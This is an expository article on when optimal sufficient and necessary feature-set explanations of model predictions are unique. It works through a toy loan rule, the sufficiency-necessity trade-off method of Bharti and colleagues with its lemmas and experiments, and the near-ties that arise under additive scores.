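# Uniqueness of optimal sufficient and necessary feature sets in explanations of model predictions

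## What it means for an explanation to be the only best one

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a certain output for a certain input. It comes after training and does not change the model. The input consists of features, such as the entries on a loan application, the pixels of an image, or the words of a review. Many explanation methods give every feature a score. Others give a small set of features as the reason for the prediction. They usually find this set by optimisation, which means searching the possible sets for the one that best meets a stated criterion.

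An optimal explanation is unique if exactly one feature set best meets the criterion for optimality. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a text classifier for which the words "Tastes" and "good" are enough to produce a certain prediction, and so are "Tastes" and "refreshing". Many methods return only one such set, so two people could receive different but equally true explanations of the same prediction by the same model. Whether an optimal explanation is unique depends on the model, the input and, to a surprising degree, how the criterion is worded.

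### Keeping features and removing them

The two recurring criteria for a set of features are sufficiency and necessity. A set is sufficient if the model's prediction stays the same when all other features are removed. It is necessary if removing it returns the prediction to an uninformative average. Removal is hard to define because most models need a value for every feature to compute anything. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, compared 26 removal-based methods and found many replacements for the missing values: zeros, fixed defaults such as grey pixels, blurred image patches, and random draws, which may or may not depend on the remaining features. The distribution that random draws come from is the reference distribution.

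Write f for the model, x for the input, S for a set of features and R for the rest. Keep S at its observed values, fill R with draws, and average the output:

f_S(x) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

With nothing kept, this average is the baseline prediction, f_∅(x). Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, and earlier in the 2024 preprint of the same title, use these averages to define two distances:

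sufficiency gap of S = distance between f(x) and f_S(x)

necessity gap of S = distance between f_R(x) and f_∅(x)

A set is sufficient within a tolerance ε if its sufficiency gap is at most ε, and necessary within ε if its necessity gap is at most ε. Both notions are exact when ε = 0.

In an older tradition rooted in logic, which does not use averages, S is sufficient if f(x_S, z_R) = f(x) for every possible input z, so no values of the remaining features could change the predicted class. The logical counterpart is the contrastive set. S is contrastive if f(z_S, x_R) ≠ f(x) for at least one z, so changing S alone can flip the class. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) note in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that a set is sufficient exactly when the features outside it do not form a contrastive set. A probabilistic version, between the logical and average-based definitions, requires the class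 to stay the same with probability at least δ when the other features vary. Setting δ = 1 gives the logical definition.

For a model that outputs only 1 or 0, the averaged and logical notions of exact sufficiency coincide under full support, the condition that every combination of feature values can occur. This is because an average of ones and zeros equals 1 only if every draw gives 1. With numerical outputs, the two notions can differ because draws above f(x) can offset draws below it, so a set that barely constrains the output can have a gap of zero.

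Sufficient sets from which no feature can be removed are also called "sufficient reasons", "abductive explanations" and "prime implicant explanations". The term "necessary" is more confusing because papers apply it to different things. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, Darwiche and Ji (2022) use "necessary reasons" for certain logical clauses (the prime implicates of a formula that characterises the decision), which belong with contrastive sets and not with the necessity gap. Bassan, Amir and Katz call a single feature necessary if it belongs to every sufficient set of the prediction. "Indispensable" is a clearer word for such a feature. Their theorem gives a quick test, since a feature is indispensable if and only if changing it alone can flip the class.

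### The loan rule

An invented lending rule is small enough to work through by hand. A lender approves an application if income is high, or if savings are high and there is a guarantor:

f(x) = x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃)

Here x₁ stands for income, x₂ for savings and x₃ for the guarantor, each 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. One applicant meets all three conditions, (1,1,1), and gets the loan. One might keep any of eight sets of features.

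| Features kept | Is approval certain, whatever the rest? | Can a feature be left out? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | |
| income | yes | no |
| savings | no | |
| guarantor | no | |
| income, savings | yes | yes, savings |
| income, guarantor | yes | yes, guarantor |
| savings, guarantor | yes | no |
| all three | yes | yes, any one of them |

Five of the eight sets are sufficient, but only {income} and {savings, guarantor} contain no unnecessary features. These two sets share no feature, so no feature is indispensable to this approval. The test above gives the same result, since no single change would have reversed the approval. Reversing it requires changing either income and savings or income and the guarantor, and these pairs are the smallest contrastive sets.

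The pair {income, savings} also shows why contrastive and necessary sets need separate names. The pair is contrastive because changing both features can turn approval into refusal. But if we remove them and fill in random values, the applicant still has the guarantor, so the average prediction stays above the baseline for a random applicant and the pair is not exactly necessary.

All of this assumes that any combination of values can occur. Suppose that in the lender's data everyone with high savings also has a high income. If the draws depend on the features that stay fixed, {savings} is now sufficient too, because every draw with high savings also has a high income. If the draws don't depend on those features, {savings} is still not sufficient, as long as some applicants have neither a high income nor a guarantor. The lender's rule is the same in both cases, so whether {income} is the only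 sufficient set of its size depends here on the reference distribution.

### Three problems under one name

The complete input is always sufficient, so sufficiency alone is useless as a criterion for explanations. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) gives this as one reason most studies look for small sets, along with a widespread belief that people find them easier to interpret. A search can favor small sets in three different ways, all of which can be described as "finding the best set".

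One way to pose the problem, used by Bharti and colleagues, is to look for the set of at most τ features with the smallest sufficiency gap. The solution is unique if every other set within that cap has a larger gap. For the approved applicant, {income} is the unique solution when the cap is one. When the cap is two, the solution is no longer unique because four sets have a gap of zero: {income}, {income, savings}, {income, guarantor} and {savings, guarantor}. The problem as posed includes no criterion for choosing the shortest of them.

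One can also fix the gap and minimise the size. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) look for a set with the fewest features among all those that keep the class with probability at least δ. Such a smallest set, called "cardinality-minimal" in the literature, is unique if no other set of that size qualifies. Under exact sufficiency, the approved applicant has one smallest set, {income}, but a looser tolerance may also admit {savings} or {guarantor}. Smallest sets can tie under exact sufficiency too. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) describe a model that takes two integers and outputs class 1 unless both are zero or negative. For the input (3, 2), either integer alone guarantees class 1.

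The weakest requirement is that the set be subset-minimal, meaning that it is sufficient and no smaller set inside it is. Bassan, Huang and Katz illustrate the difference between smallest and subset-minimal sets with the same formula as the loan rule, at the same input (1,1,1). {Savings, guarantor} is not a smallest set, but removing either feature means approval is no longer guaranteed. The approved applicant therefore has two subset-minimal sets, and for larger models the number can grow exponentially with the number of features. Having only one subset-minimal set is a strong property because any sufficient set can be reduced to a subset-minimal one. If there is only one, every sufficient set contains it, so each of its features is indispensable.

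The three kinds of uniqueness imply one another mostly in one direction. Every smallest set is subset-minimal, so if there is only one subset-minimal set, it is also the only smallest set. The only smallest set is in turn the only solution under a size cap equal to its own size, since every other set within that cap misses the tolerance and so has a larger gap. The converse can fail, as with the loan rule, which has only one smallest set but more than one subset-minimal set. Claiming that "the optimal explanation is unique" is therefore incomplete without specifying which problem the set solves and with which cap or tolerance.

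Subset-minimal sets are easier to compute than smallest sets, which pushes practice towards the kind of minimality where ties are most common. Ignatiev and colleagues give an algorithm for each kind. To find a subset-minimal set, their procedure starts with all the features, tries deleting each in turn, and makes a deletion permanent if the remaining features are still sufficient. This takes one call to a logical solver per feature, whereas finding a smallest set can take exponentially many calls in the worst case. But the subset-minimal result depends on the order of the deletions, as Bassan, Amir and Katz also observe, and the person who reads the explanation never sees that order. On the loan rule, if the procedure tries income first, it deletes it, because savings and guarantor are sufficient without it. It can then delete neither of the others, so the result is {savings, guarantor}.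 If it tries savings or guarantor first, the result is {income}. Of the six possible orders, two lead to {savings, guarantor} and four to {income}.

When a sufficient set only has to make the prediction likely enough, rather than certain, even deleting features one at a time is no longer guaranteed to find a minimal set. In the logical setting, a sufficient set stays sufficient when another feature is kept, but in the probabilistic setting it can become insufficient. For example, suppose an applicant has high income, low savings and a guarantor. Keeping only the low savings makes approval less likely than keeping nothing, because the applicant can no longer qualify through savings and a guarantor. Bassan, Huang and Katz show that one-at-a-time deletion can therefore stop at a set that still contains a smaller sufficient set. To match the definition, "nothing can be dropped" must mean that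 no group of features can be dropped, not only that no single feature can.

### A unique optimum with a rival

Suppose the lender tells the approved applicant that income was the reason, and correctly adds that {income} is the only smallest sufficient set. The applicant may well conclude, wrongly, that the approval depended on income, when the savings and the guarantor would have secured the loan even with a low income. {savings, guarantor} is also sufficient for approval, but the optimisation compared sets by length, and this one has one more feature than {income}.

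Length is also only one possible standard. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) let the user supply the order of preference. Their procedure returns every candidate explanation that passes a sufficiency threshold, unless a candidate the user prefers to it also passes, so it can return more than one. An applicant whose job is insecure might rank savings above income, and {savings, guarantor} could then rank above {income}, even though the model, the input and the sufficient sets are the same. Uniqueness therefore depends partly on the criterion used. A proof that the smallest set is unique shows that no other sufficient set is as short, but someone who wants to know whether the prediction had other grounds needs the list of subset-minimal sets.

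### Why explanations of one decision differ

Explanations of a single decision can vary for reasons other than ties between sets. The most familiar reason is that many different models fit the same data about equally well, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect in 2001. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) surveys work in which such models differ in the importance they give to features. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites a finding by Brunet and colleagues that models with nearly identical overall performance can give conflicting explanations of the same decision. These explanations differ because they describe different models, so fixing one model removes this variation.

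Randomness inside the explanation method can also make explanations disagree. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies SHAP, a popular method that scores each feature by its average contribution across combinations of the other features. In the paper's opening example, a classifier refuses an applicant a loan. One run of SHAP ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run, with the same trained model and the same application, ranks savings status, checking account status and credit history highest. Across four datasets, retraining the model generally caused more of the disagreement than rerunning SHAP did on the smaller datasets, and less on the larger ones.

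Yet the exact scores that SHAP approximates, the Shapley values, are unique once one has settled how to value each set of features. Much of the disagreement between runs comes from sampling, which the method needs because the exact calculation takes 2^(d−1) subsets per feature for d features. In principle, more computation would remove that part of it. (Different methods can also disagree because they have different targets. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) makes the case that Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets are two different kinds of correct answer, even for a trivial model.)

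Uniqueness in the strict sense concerns only whether one fixed model has several optima. The term "explanation multiplicity" does not keep this question separate. Hwang and colleagues use it for variation between runs of one method, while *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) applies it to cases where several explanations of the same sample look equally plausible. Sampling error can also look like a true tie. In a near-tie, where the gaps of two sets differ by less than the estimation error, the set that ranks best may change from run to run even though the exact optimum is unique. The loan rule has no variation between runs and no sampling error. One can check all eight sets by hand, and {income} and {savings, guarantor} both remain however often one repeats the calculation.

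## A method that trades sufficiency against necessity

In the loan example, {income} and {savings, guarantor} are both sufficient, so the approved applicant could be given either as the reason for the decision. If the chosen features must preserve the prediction when kept and also change it when removed, fewer sets will qualify, perhaps only one. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* combines these two requirements in a single optimisation problem. Bharti and colleagues designed the method to find explanations that miss nothing important, rather than to guarantee uniqueness. A sufficient set often does miss something, because the features outside it may carry enough information to produce the same prediction. The method is still a good test of whether adding necessity makes the best set unique.

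### Three problems and one weight

The sufficiency problem is the search for the smallest sufficiency gap under a size cap τ. The necessity problem looks for the smallest necessity gap under the same cap. The combined problem, which Bharti and colleagues call "unified", minimises a weighted average of the two:

combined gap of S = α · (sufficiency gap of S) + (1 − α) · (necessity gap of S)

The user picks the weight α from 0 to 1. Only sufficiency counts at α = 1 and only necessity at α = 0, while for values in between a set has to do reasonably well on both. All three problems are NP-hard for general models, so every known algorithm needs a search that grows exponentially with the number of features in the worst case.

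### The loan rule under three size caps

Suppose that an applicant has a high income, savings and a guarantor each with probability 1/2, independently. A random applicant has a high income with probability 1/2, and has savings and a guarantor but no high income with probability 1/8. The baseline prediction is therefore 5/8, which is 3/8 below the prediction of 1 for the applicant who meets all three conditions.

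Take {income, savings} as an example. With both kept, approval is certain, so the sufficiency gap is 0. With both removed, only the guarantor remains, and approval then requires a high income or high savings, which has probability 3/4. That is 1/8 above the baseline, so the necessity gap is 1/8. The same calculation for all eight sets gives this table:

| Set | Average prediction with the set kept | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap | Combined gap at α = 1/2 |
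|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| income | 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| savings | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 5/16 |
| guarantor | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 5/16 |
| income, savings | 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| income, guarantor | 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| savings, guarantor | 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| all three | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The solutions at each cap follow from it:

| Size cap | Sufficiency problem | Necessity problem | Combined problem, α = 1/2 |
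|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {income} | the empty set, {income}, {savings} and {guarantor} tie at 3/8 | {income} |
| 2 | {income}, {income, savings}, {income, guarantor} and {savings, guarantor} tie at 0 | {income, savings} and {income, guarantor} tie at 1/8 | {income, savings} and {income, guarantor} tie at 1/16 |
| 3 | the same four sets and the complete input tie at 0 | the complete input | the complete input |

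When a set can contain at most one feature, four sets tie on necessity, because an applicant who loses any one of the three features is still certain to get the loan. Any α above 0 gives sufficiency some weight, which breaks the tie in favor of {income}.

With a cap of two features, {income} and {savings, guarantor} are sufficient but have a necessity gap of 3/8, so the combined problem excludes them for every α below 1. The two pairs that contain income remain tied as the optimal sets. Adjusting α does not separate them, since both have a combined gap of (1 − α)/8. At α = 1, all four sets are optimal.

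This tie comes from a symmetry. Savings and guarantor play interchangeable roles in the rule, the applicant has both, and both follow the same distribution. Swapping them changes nothing, so {income, savings} and {income, guarantor} must have the same gaps and will tie however those gaps are combined. A unique best set would have to contain both savings and guarantor or neither. Under a cap of two features, the only such sets are the empty set, {income} and {savings, guarantor}, and none of them gets below 3/16.

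A slight asymmetry would break the tie without making the choice much more meaningful. If 49% of applicants have high savings and 51% have a guarantor, the necessity gap is about 0.120 for {income, savings} and 0.130 for {income, guarantor}. {Income, savings} is then the unique solution, but only because high savings are slightly rarer than guarantors. Estimating the gaps by random draws would take about 15,000 draws per set before the difference reached two standard errors.

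The two winning pairs are also odd reasons for an approval. Income alone guarantees the loan, so neither pair is subset-minimal among sufficient sets, and the second feature is included only to reduce the necessity gap. The answer also omits {savings, guarantor}, the applicant's other complete reason for approval.

The result at a cap of three is unique but useless. The complete input is always sufficient, and removing it leaves the baseline, so its combined gap is always zero. Once the cap reaches the number of features, any unique solution to the combined problem must therefore be the complete input. Adding necessity does not remove the need for a cap, and it can make the complete input the only solution.

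### What the lemmas and the theorem guarantee

Bharti and colleagues prove two lemmas and a theorem about solutions to the combined problem. Lemma 4.1 converts a small combined gap into a bound on each of its parts. For α strictly between 0 and 1, if S solves the combined problem with a combined gap of ε, then

sufficiency gap of S ≤ ε/α

necessity gap of S ≤ ε/(1 − α)

Neither gap can be negative, so neither weighted term can exceed the sum. At α = 1/2, the pair {income, savings} has a combined gap of 1/16, and the lemma bounds each of its gaps by 1/8. Its necessity gap is exactly 1/8, so the bound is tight here. The bound is looser towards the ends of the scale. At α = 0.9, for example, the necessity gap may be up to ten times the combined gap. The proof does not use the fact that S is optimal, so the bounds hold for every set with the same combined gap and cannot be used to distinguish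 one solution from another.

Lemma 4.2 needs a stronger version of each property. A set is super-sufficient within ε if it is sufficient within ε and remains so whatever other features one adds to it. Super-necessity is the same condition for necessity. Let S be sufficient within ε and N necessary within ε, with ε less than half the distance between the prediction and the baseline. If S is super-sufficient or N is super-necessary, then

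S ∩ N ≠ ∅

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose S is super-sufficient and shares no feature with N. Then S lies among the features that remain when N is removed. Because S is super-sufficient, the average prediction from those remaining features is within ε of f(x). Because N is necessary, the same average is within ε of the baseline. The prediction and the baseline are then at most 2ε apart, which contradicts the condition on ε. The argument for a super-necessary N is similar.

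The lemma guarantees that a sufficient set overlaps with a necessary one, but not that two sufficient sets overlap, which is what matters to someone who receives only one of them. The lemma applies to the loan rule at ε = 1/8, which is below the limit of 3/16. Within that tolerance, the necessary sets are {income, savings}, {income, guarantor} and the complete input. The sufficient sets {income} and {savings, guarantor} each share a feature with every one of these necessary sets, but they have no feature in common.

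The lemma explains why necessary sets grow when a prediction has several grounds. If a prediction has five super-sufficient sets, no two of which share a feature, a necessary set must include something from each, so it has at least five features. On the loan rule, it must include income and one of the other two features, and the tie at a cap of two arises because either of those two will do. Ignatiev and others proved an exact logical counterpart in 2020, as Bharti and colleagues note: each subset-minimal contrastive set is a minimal set that includes at least one feature from every subset-minimal sufficient set, and the same holds with the roles reversed.

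This gives the combined method one advantage over sufficiency alone. If a set's necessity gap is small enough for Lemma 4.2 to apply, every other super-sufficient set shares at least one feature with it. An applicant who is told "income and savings" has heard at least part of every sufficient reason for the approval, while one who is told only "income" has heard no part of {savings, guarantor}. But the overlap can be as small as one feature, and {income, guarantor} has the same advantage as {income, savings}.

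Theorem 4.1 comes closest to a statement about the solution itself. Let S be a super-sufficient solution of the sufficiency problem with τ₁ features, and N a super-necessary solution of the necessity problem with τ₂ features, both within an ε that meets the condition of Lemma 4.2. Then there is a solution U of the combined problem such that

combined gap of U ≤ ε and max(τ₁, τ₂) ≤ |U| < τ₁ + τ₂

If one of S and N contains the other, U is the larger of the two.

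To prove this, Bharti and colleagues let U be the union of S and N. Adding features to S keeps it sufficient within ε, and adding features to N keeps it necessary within ε, so U is both. The weighted average of its two gaps is therefore also at most ε. U has at least as many features as the larger of S and N, and fewer than τ₁ + τ₂ because Lemma 4.2 guarantees that S and N overlap.

The proof shows that the union has a small combined gap, but not that it has the smallest, because the proof does not compare the union with other sets. The theorem nevertheless describes the union as a solution. It also does not specify which size cap applies to the combined problem. On the loan rule with ε = 1/8, if S = {income} and N = {income, savings}, the union is {income, savings}, which has a combined gap of 1/16 at α = 1/2. No set has a smaller gap under a cap of two, but under a cap of three the complete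 input has a gap of zero.

The proof also doesn't rule out a second solution. In discussing the nested case, Bharti and colleagues write that the necessary set "is in fact the solution" to the combined problem. But at a cap of two, the necessity problem on the loan rule has two solutions, {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}, and both contain {income}. Starting from either one, the theorem yields that same set. The preprint also refers to "the minimizer" in a remark after a corollary that links small gaps to conditional independence. This is probably just a habit of phrasing, because neither the corollary nor the remark depends on there being only one minimizer.

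The abstract of the published version of *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, from March 2025, does not claim uniqueness either. It is motivated partly by the fact that explanations often vary between methods. Variation among the equally good answers of a single method is a separate problem. *Let Me Explain, Again* (Pilgrim, Bharti and colleagues, 2026), which shares two of the earlier paper's three authors, addresses this problem for sufficient explanations.

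Super-sufficiency is a demanding condition, and Theorem 4.1 also requires super-necessity. Every sufficient set of the applicant with all three features is super-sufficient, because each favourable fact can only help. For the earlier applicant, adding low savings to {guarantor} raises the sufficiency gap from 1/4 to 1/2. Image classifiers can behave the same way. In an example from *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), a classifier labels a small set of pixels "ladybug", as it does the whole picture. Adding just 20 more pixels from that picture changes the label to "adolescent newt (eft)".

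### Does the Shapley value settle the choice?

Bharti and colleagues also relate the combined gap to the Shapley value, which might seem to offer a way out because Shapley values are unique. They treat the set S and the remaining features R as the only two players in a game. A coalition's payoff is minus the distance between f(x) and the average prediction with that coalition's features kept. The Shapley value of S averages what S contributes when it joins first and when it joins second. At α = 1/2, Bharti and colleagues show that

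Shapley value of S ≥ distance between f(x) and the baseline − combined gap of S

A set with a small combined gap must therefore have a large Shapley value in its own two-player game. For {income, savings}, the right-hand side of the inequality is 3/8 − 1/16 = 5/16. The Shapley value is also 5/16, because the inequality becomes an equality when the average predictions all lie between the baseline and f(x), as they do for this applicant.

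The value for {income, guarantor} is also 5/16. The Shapley formula assigns a unique value to each player in a fixed game, but each candidate set defines a different game, and players in different games can have equal values. Searching for the set with the largest Shapley value ends in the same tie as searching for the set with the smallest combined gap.

### How far the solution moves with α

To see how much the weight matters, Bharti and colleagues ran experiments on two tabular datasets with ten features each. For the first, they generated correlated, normally distributed features and computed the response as a weighted sum of the features plus noise, with each coefficient half the one before it. They then fitted a linear regression. The second dataset contained California records from ACSIncome, a collection of American survey data with features such as age, education and occupation.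 They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with about 81% accuracy.

For each model, they took 100 new samples and solved the combined problem at caps of 3, 6 and 9, with α running from 0 to 1. They drew replacement values for the removed features from the distribution of those features conditional on the remaining ones. This choice matters for the regression because, if the features were independent, the two gaps of a linear model would be equal for every set and α would have no effect. They compared the solution at each α with the solution at α = 0 using the Hamming distance, the number of features in exactly one of the two sets, which they normalised and averaged over the samples.

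| Size cap | Linear regression | ACSIncome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | the distance rises steadily with α | the distance rises steadily with α |
| 6 | a steep rise at low α, then a slower one | a steep rise at low α, then a slower one |
| 9 | little change up to about α = 0.8, then a sharp rise | much the same as at a cap of 3 |

Bharti and colleagues conclude that the optimal set can vary significantly with the cap and with the balance between sufficiency and necessity. That is probably right, but their measure cannot show how much of the change is due to α. It is the distance between one solution at α = 0 and one solution at another value of α. If either problem has several solutions, that distance also depends on which one the solver returned, and the preprint gives no rule for breaking ties.

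The loan rule shows how large this effect can be. Under a cap of two, α = 0 and α = 1/2 have the same two solutions, but a solver that returns {income, savings} at α = 0 and {income, guarantor} at α = 1/2 still produces a distance of two features out of three. Under a cap of one, the necessity problem has four solutions and the combined problem has only {income}. The distance is then two out of three for every α above zero if the solver returns {savings} at α = 0, and zero throughout if it returns {income}.

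Averaging over 100 samples does not remove this effect, because Hamming distances cannot be negative and so the differences caused by arbitrary choices cannot cancel out. Confidence intervals do not reveal it either. They describe how much the average would vary with other samples, and an interval can be narrow even when the average is largely a result of tie-breaking.

It is hard to guess how common ties were in these two experiments. The regression uses continuous features, so exact ties should be rare, but near-ties could still be frequent with hundreds of candidate sets. Exact ties are more plausible for the random forest because its output changes in steps, and many changes to a feature leave the output the same.

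With ten features, one can easily compute the gaps of every candidate set. A cap of three allows only 176 sets (the empty set, 10 single features, 45 pairs and 120 triples), a cap of six allows 848, and a cap of nine allows 1,023. One pass per sample is enough for all values of α, since α only reweights the two gaps. For each α, one would then list every set whose combined gap is within estimation error of the smallest, and compare this list with the one at α = 0.

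The shortest and longest distances between a set on one list and a set on the other matter most. The shortest is the least that any solver's answer must change when α changes. If it is zero, some set is optimal at both weights, and the solver could have returned that set both times. The longest is the most that a solver's answer could change, depending on which optimal sets it happens to return. On the loan rule with a cap of two, the shortest distance between α = 0 and α = 1/2 is zero and the longest is two features out of three.

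When there are too many sets to list, repeated runs can partly substitute for listing them. One solves the same problem several times at the same α, with different random seeds and ties broken arbitrarily, and measures the Hamming distance between the resulting sets. Changing α has a demonstrable effect only if the sets then differ by more than this distance. Hwang and colleagues use this kind of control for SHAP, comparing the disagreement between runs with randomised baselines.

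### Brain scans and smiling faces

Images have too many pixels to list every candidate set, so Bharti and colleagues solved a relaxed version of the problem. They let each pixel take a weight between 0 and 1, which turns the set into a mask. They also replaced the strict size cap with two penalties, one on the mask's total weight and one on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The smoothness penalty favours compact patches over scattered pixels that have the same effect on the model. It can therefore break ties, but based on the mask's shape rather than the model's behaviour.

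One experiment used brain scans from a public collection of 752,803 in which specialists had labelled haemorrhages. Bharti and colleagues took 20 scans that a neural network already trained to detect haemorrhages had classified as positive, and optimised a separate mask for each scan at α = 0, 1/2 and 1. Each mask started with random weights and was adjusted over 1,000 rounds. They replaced removed pixels with their average value over the training images and used 10 random draws for each estimate of the average prediction.

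The sufficient masks highlighted one or two haemorrhages in a scan and never all of them. In one scan with haemorrhages in both frontal lobes, the sufficient mask contained only those on the left, which were among the larger ones. The necessary mask contained all the haemorrhages. Given Lemma 4.2, this pattern is expected if single haemorrhages are often enough for the prediction, because a necessary mask must then include part of each. The experiment did not test whether the haemorrhages on the right would have been sufficient alone.

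When Bharti and colleagues hid everything in the necessary mask of that scan, the network's output fell to about 0.64, its output for the average training image. So hiding a necessary mask need not reverse the prediction. If the network classifies scans above 0.5 as positive, it still classifies this one as positive with every haemorrhage hidden. Because this baseline is so high and the original output cannot exceed 1, the tolerance in Lemma 4.2 has to be below 0.18.

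In some of the scans, the necessary mask and the combined mask were nearly identical, and the sufficient mask lay roughly inside the necessary one. Bharti and colleagues present this as an example of Theorem 4.1. The masks fit the theorem, but its conditions include super-sufficiency and super-necessity, which nobody can check for every larger set of pixels in a 512 × 512 image. The ladybug image whose prediction changed to newt is a reason not to assume super-sufficiency.

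They also compared their masks with those of four established methods, including Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, which score pixels without optimising for sufficiency or necessity. They turned the scores into sets by keeping the pixels above a threshold. Many of these methods found sufficient sets at low thresholds, but none found necessary sets. The combined mask met both criteria but was larger.

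For the other image experiment, Bharti and colleagues used CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, and trained a network to recognise smiles with about 94% accuracy. They then trained one model to produce sufficient masks and another to produce necessary masks, instead of optimising each mask separately, and tested both on 100 smiling faces. Each model returns one mask per photograph even when several would do equally well, so its consistency is not evidence that the best mask is unique.

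The necessary masks were more sufficient than the sufficient ones, apparently because the necessary masks were larger. The training settings may explain part of that size difference. Bharti and colleagues set the penalty on total weight ten times as high for the generator of sufficient masks (1 against 0.1), and the smoothness penalty ten times as high for the generator of necessary masks. For the brain scans, they used the same penalties at every α, which makes those masks easier to compare.

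The sufficient mask for a smiling face covered only the smile. To illustrate what the mask left out, Bharti and colleagues kept everything outside it and had an image generator fill in the gap. The generator consistently filled in a smile, and the network's prediction did not change. They take this as evidence that the smile region is not necessary. The result also bears on uniqueness, because the smile region and the rest of the face each preserve the prediction and so are two sufficient sets with no pixel in common. A search with a small size cap would not return the rest of the face, which is far too large, but its sufficiency shows that the prediction did not depend on the masked region.

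The strength of that evidence depends on the reference distribution. The generator fills in missing parts of a face to match the rest, so it adds a smiling mouth to a face with dimples and narrowed eyes, and the rest of the face can be sufficient without the original mouth. Similarly, high savings became sufficient for the loan when they always came with a high income. To train the masks, Bharti and colleagues had instead filled removed pixels with average values. With an average patch in place of the mouth, the rest of the face might no longer be sufficient.

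The necessary mask also covered the dimples and eyes. When only the part of the image outside this mask was kept, half of the generated faces had no smile, and the network predicted no smile for them.

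## An additive score, where the best set is almost always unique but fragile

When a search returns a mask for a brain scan, we cannot tell whether another mask is equally good. A linear score is simple enough that we can work this out mathematically. With a cap on the set's size, the best set is unique for almost every input, though the difference between its score and the second-best score can be too small to measure.

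### One formula for both gaps

Suppose the lender replaces its rule with a credit score, a weighted sum of d numerical features plus a constant:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

Suppose also that the features are independent under the reference distribution, and write μᵢ for the mean of feature i. Because the score is linear, filling in a removed feature with random draws has the same effect on the average as filling in its mean. The contribution of feature i is the amount the score loses when this happens:

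cᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

Keeping S and removing the rest takes away the contributions of the rest, so f(x) − f_S(x) is the sum of cᵢ over the features outside S. For the necessity gap, one starts from the baseline, where every feature is at its mean, and puts back the observed values of the features outside S. This adds exactly the same contributions, so

sufficiency gap of S = necessity gap of S = | sum of cᵢ over all i not in S |

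The sufficiency and necessity problems therefore have the same solutions at every size cap. The combined problem has these solutions too, since a weighted average of two equal numbers is that same number for any α. The same holds for any score that adds up a separate function of each feature, if cᵢ is the function's value at xᵢ minus the function's average.

Independence matters when the draws of the removed features depend on the features that stay fixed. For example, suppose f(x) = x₁ + x₂, the features are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 1/2, and the input is (2, 1). With x₁ fixed at 2, the average draw of x₂ is 1, which is its actual value, so {x₁} has a sufficiency gap of 0. With x₁ removed and x₂ fixed at 1, the average draw of x₁ is 1/2. The average prediction is then 1.5, against a baseline of 0, so {x₁} has a necessity gap of 1.5. This difference between the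 two gaps is why α could change the solutions for the regression in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*.

### Why exact ties are rare under a size cap

If every contribution is positive, the gap of a set is the sum of the contributions it leaves out. With a cap of τ, the best set consists of the τ largest contributions. It is unique if and only if the smallest contribution inside the set is strictly larger than the largest one outside it.

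With mixed signs, two different sets S and T tie if the contributions they leave out add up to the same number or to opposite numbers. Either condition is a linear equation in the cᵢ, and because S and T differ, at least one cᵢ has a non-zero coefficient. The solutions of such an equation form a flat surface without volume, like a plane in three-dimensional space. There are only finitely many pairs of sets, so if the contributions have a continuous joint distribution, the probability that they lie on any of these surfaces is zero.

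The contributions have such a distribution if the features do and no weight is zero. A feature with weight zero contributes nothing to any prediction, so adding it to an optimal set that is below the cap produces a tie. Two copies of the same feature also violate the assumption, since their values are always equal.

Nikolova (2013), in *Description of the minimizers of least squares regularized with ℓ₀-norm*, uses the same kind of argument for a regression problem. The problem is to choose a set of columns and their weights to fit a data vector, with a fixed penalty for each column used. Two sets can both be optimal only if the data vector satisfies an exact quadratic equation, which only a negligible set of data vectors does. Her theorem requires that the penalty be large enough and that no two sets of columns of the same size span the same space.

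Nikolova calls a property generic if it holds on an open and dense set of cases. This is stronger than holding with probability one, because the property also still holds after small enough changes in the data. Uniqueness is generic in both her problem and the lender's, but it may hold only under very small changes. She checked the condition on the columns for 1,000 random matrices with five rows and ten columns, and all of them met it. On a scale from 0, where two of the spaces coincide, to 1, the narrowest separation was 0.1085 for single columns but only 0.0001 for sets of up to four.

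### A margin of 0.01

Let an applicant's contributions be c = (5, 4, 3.99, 1), for income, savings, the guarantor's income and years in the current job. Under a cap of two features, {income, savings} leaves out 3.99 + 1 = 4.99, while {income, guarantor's income} leaves out 4 + 1 = 5.00. Every other pair leaves out at least 6.00. The unique optimum is therefore {income, savings}, by a margin of 0.01.

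If the score has a known formula, one can compute these sums directly. If one can only query the model, one has to estimate the gaps from random draws, and the standard error of an average over n draws is the standard deviation of a single draw divided by √n. If that standard deviation is 1, a standard error of 0.005 takes 1/0.005² = 40,000 draws per set. Even then, with separate draws for the two sets, the standard error of the difference between their gaps is about 0.007, and the wrong set comes out ahead about 8% of the time. The margin doesn't reach two standard errors until 80,000 draws per set. With ten draws, the number used per estimate for the brain scans, the wrong set would come out ahead almost half the time.

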